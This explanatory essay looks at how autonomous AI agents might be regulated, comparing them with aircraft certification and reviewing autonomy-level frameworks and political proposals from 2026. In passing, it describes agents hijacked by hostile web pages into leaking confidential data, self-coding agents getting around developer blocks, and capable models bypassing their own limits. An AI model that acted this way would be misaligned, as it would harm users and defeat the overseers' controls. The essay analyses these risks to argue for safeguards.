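A company can test how a medical drone chooses a landing site because the task stays the same. An AI agent's tasks may change every day, depending on what its user asks for. The agent is a model that carries out these tasks through software tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a payment service.

OpenAI launched agents called Dots in September 2026 and opened them to subscribers on its cheaper Plus plan on 2 December. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot detects that a television its user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper. It checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Plus subscribers in the United States can also approve and complete purchases inside ChatGPT, and that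 Dots can sign in to websites through a password manager.

### What the law requires before release

California, New York and Illinois have passed transparency laws for AI developers. As Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, these laws are meant to make developers disclose their safety procedures and the tests they run, and report critical safety incidents. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also assess and reduce serious risks. Article 14 of the Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems, which normally don't include shopping assistants.

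None of these laws works like certification. Under a transparency law, the developer largely chooses its own tests and decides whether the results are good enough. By contrast, even a small drone in Europe must meet technical requirements that its manufacturer didn't write before it can carry a class label.

Developers sometimes hold a model back. OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns less than a day before it launched Dots on an older model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents*. A competitor with the same concerns about its own model might have released it.

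### Stopping at agents that write their own code

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) sorts systems into five levels by how much the model controls. At the first level, the model only produces an output. At the second, it chooses between paths that engineers wrote. At the third, it chooses which function to run, and at the fourth, which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code. Mitchell and colleagues think the risks grow at each level. They would permit the first four but argue that nobody should develop the fifth.

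At lower levels of autonomy, developers control the code available to an agent, so they can, for instance, block it from contacting strangers. An agent that writes its own code may find a way around such a block that the developers didn't foresee.

It is less clear what the fifth level includes. The table of levels puts any model that creates and executes new code there, which would rule out ordinary programming assistants. The introduction describes code that goes "beyond predefined constraints", which would allow an assistant to run its code inside a closed test environment. The second reading is easier to defend. Mitchell and colleagues found "no clear benefit" in full autonomy, but Amodei wrote in June 2026 that AI models write most of the code at major AI companies, and an assistant that can run its code can also find its own mistakes. The second reading depends on the assistant being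 unable to get out of the test environment.

In 1980, American computers falsely reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles, and people discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. The incident is good evidence for human review when the reviewers have independent information and time to use it, but much weaker evidence for asking a busy user to click a button to approve a refund.

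Supporters of full autonomy argue that it could offset human error, and that more general AI could help with problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even over general AI. That would be an easy choice if keeping control meant losing little of the benefit, but they don't estimate how much would be lost.

### Levels based on what the user does

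*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role and treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's capabilities. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), meant for organisations that build their own agents, adopts the five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. The right-hand column of the table applies the levels to buying a television.

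| Level | User's role | What the agent might do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator: directs every action | Fills in the order form when told to |
| 2 | Collaborator: plans and acts together with the agent | Compares prices while the user reads reviews |
| 3 | Consultant: gives expertise and preferences | Runs the search and asks what size the user wants |
| 4 | Approver: gives permission in specified risky situations | Chooses a television and asks before paying |
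| 5 | Observer: can only monitor | Buys the television and records the purchase |

Feng and colleagues suggest using the levels, which forbid nothing by themselves, in "autonomy certificates" that would govern how agents behave. For example, certificates could limit a shopping agent to level 4 but let an agent that sorts holiday photos work at level 5.

A certificate would need to specify more than the level number. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such scales, describes the approver as someone the agent contacts only when it meets an obstacle it can't resolve. An agent with a stored bank card rarely meets an obstacle at checkout, so under that description it could spend money without asking. Feng and colleagues also allow the "user" to be another AI. That raises the same problem as EASA's delegated oversight, because two agents built on the same model may make the same mistake.

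### Combining autonomy with generality and capability

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) would judge autonomy together with generality, meaning the range of tasks a system can do, and intelligence, meaning roughly how well it does them. According to the essay's website, nobody should build systems that are high in all three until people can guarantee that the systems are secure. Aguirre would still permit powerful tools.

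A chess program plays better than any person but does nothing else, so the ban would not cover it. A network that lands a small drone by itself is autonomous but narrow. A chatbot that answers expert questions in every field is capable and general, but has little autonomy if it only writes answers. If its developer gives it a browser, a bank account and a month to reach a goal, it may fall under the ban even though the model hasn't changed.

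This approach accounts for a risk that a scale of autonomy misses, which is that the combination makes a system hard to predict and hard to stop. But it is difficult to decide what counts as "high" and what counts as a guarantee. Aviation has never guaranteed safety, only a very low rate of failure, so requiring a literal guarantee could make the ban permanent. Someone who expects a failure to be irreversible might accept a permanent ban. Bainbridge similarly advised against building a system whose failures nobody could tolerate or control.

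### Political proposals in 2026

On 30 November 2026, the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can notice when it goes wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
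- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors can't get hold of it.

Britain wants the G20 countries to agree to a "Manchester Compact" on AI during its 2027 presidency of the group. The text doesn't specify which agents the compact would forbid or how quickly a person would have to be able to intervene.

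The day before, the government's AI Security Institute had told Burnham that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend, according to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026). If so, no developer can yet promise the first half of the first guardrail. People would then have to notice errors and intervene, which pilots and drivers often do badly unless designers give them clear alerts and enough time.

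Amodei's proposals are more detailed. The June essay compares AI models to aeroplanes and proposes regulation modelled on the FAA. Models above a threshold of computing power would have to undergo third-party tests in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other risks. The government could block a release only because of those risks, and there would be safeguards against political favouritism.

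In November, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation with five parts in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the most advanced models. Amodei rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. According to Parekh's (2026) newsletter summary in *AI*, the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. The government could also stop a training run inside a company, which Parekh calls close to a licence to train.

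Most of Amodei's plan limits models rather than agents, so a model that passed the tests could run a shopping agent at any of the five levels of autonomy. The waiting period is closer to an autonomy limit because it bars a model from one kind of work for a fixed time.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres per hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Two weeks may be enough to run prepared tests, but is probably too short to investigate a surprising result.

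OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's proposal, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Parekh points out that it includes no government role or means of enforcement.

### Where the comparison with aircraft fails

Aircraft certification depends on several things that agents lack, though each has a partial substitute.

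| What regulators rely on | Aircraft | AI agent | Partial substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational domain | Declared weather, places and traffic | Almost any task on almost any website | A list of permitted accounts and actions |
| Agreed failure rate | One catastrophe per billion flight hours for airliners | None | A cap on what one failure can cost |
| Stable design | Engineers assess changes before they fly | The model and its tools may change often | New tests before an update gets wide permissions |
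| Limited number of copies | The regulator can ground a fleet | Anyone with the model's files can copy it | Gradual release and a central off switch |
| Record of events | Flight recorders | Software can log each use of a tool | A log that the agent can't alter |

The first row helps to explain why EASA's draft guidance excludes artificial general intelligence.

Agents have one large advantage over aircraft in that they can be tested quickly. By the formula used for flight hours, three million tasks without a serious error would show with 95 percent confidence that an agent makes such errors less than once in a million tasks. Running that test would take about ten days with 1,000 copies each finishing a task every five minutes. But a developer that changed the model every week could not complete the test before the next version arrived.

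Checking the results could take much longer. If a person spent one minute checking each task, three million tasks would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. Another model could do the checking, but it might miss the same errors. As with armed drones, the formula doesn't cover deliberate attacks. Mitchell and colleagues describe hijacking, in which a third party instructs an agent to send out confidential information.

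Such an attack is worse when many agents run copies of the same model, because a web page that tricks one may trick them all. If a company runs all the copies on its own computers, it can switch them off within minutes, far faster than regulators grounded the 737 MAX, but nobody can switch off every copy once the model's files are public or stolen.

### Limiting money, access and messages

Because failure rates are so hard to establish, limiting the damage a failure can do may be more useful. If an agent may spend up to $50 at a time without asking, a hijacked agent could make 100 purchases in an hour and spend $5,000. Boeing made a similar mistake with MCAS, whose design limited each activation but not their combined effect. A monthly cap of $200 keeps the loss to $200 a month however badly the model behaves, if the bank enforces the cap and the agent can't change it.

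A spending cap for each user doesn't limit the total across users. If a million people use the same agent, one shared fault could cost them $200 million in a day. The company that runs the agents would therefore also need to watch for unusual spending across all of them.

Information is harder to limit than money, because a single email can reveal a medical record. An email service could let the agent write only to people the user has approved, or hold each message for ten minutes so the user can cancel it. These limits resemble containment in European drone rules, and they are only as strong as the software that enforces them. Amodei cites Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as proof that frontier models pose real cybersecurity risks, and a model that is good at breaking into other systems might also bypass its own limits.

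Limiting an agent's permissions also does little to stop a user who wants to cause harm. Someone who asks a model for help with a biological weapon may need only its answers, not its access to a bank account. Testing the model, as Amodei proposes, addresses that danger better than limiting what the agent may do.

### Large firms, lost time and evasion

Critics say such rules protect the companies that can afford them. If testing cost $5 million, it would take half the revenue of a company that brings in $10 million, but only 0.05% of the revenue of one that brings in $10 billion. Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic's support for regulation has drawn accusations of regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules to its own advantage. The reply is that small companies would be exempt because the rules cover only the frontier. That largely answers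 the objection for a start-up that builds a shopping agent on someone else's model, but not for one that hopes to compete with Anthropic. The objection would be much stronger if every agent needed its own certificate, as some drone operations do.

Limits could also slow useful work. If an agent asked for approval 40 times a day and each request took 15 seconds, its user would spend ten minutes a day answering and would probably stop reading the requests. Asking only about large payments and messages to strangers would save time and might get more careful answers.

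The worry with frontier models is falling behind other countries. The White House is wary of measures that could put American companies behind Asian rivals, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A 90-day delay could therefore use up a quarter to a half of that lead, though the actual loss should be smaller because researchers could keep working without the new model. Amodei also wants export controls and coordination with China, but coordination depends on China's agreement.

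Evasion is probably the main practical difficulty. A user could let a second program approve every request, or a developer could move abroad. Liability might deter some companies. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that companies should stay liable for harm even if they comply with safety laws, but considers Anthropic's overall approach inadequate.

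Banks, shops and email services could enforce some limits on an agent regardless of who built it, but they would first have to recognise that it is an agent. An agent that signs in with its user's password can look just like the user. A bank could issue each agent its own card number with a spending cap, and would then know which purchases an agent had made. However, a person who runs a copied model at home could still give it an ordinary card, and the bank might not be able to tell that an agent was using it.
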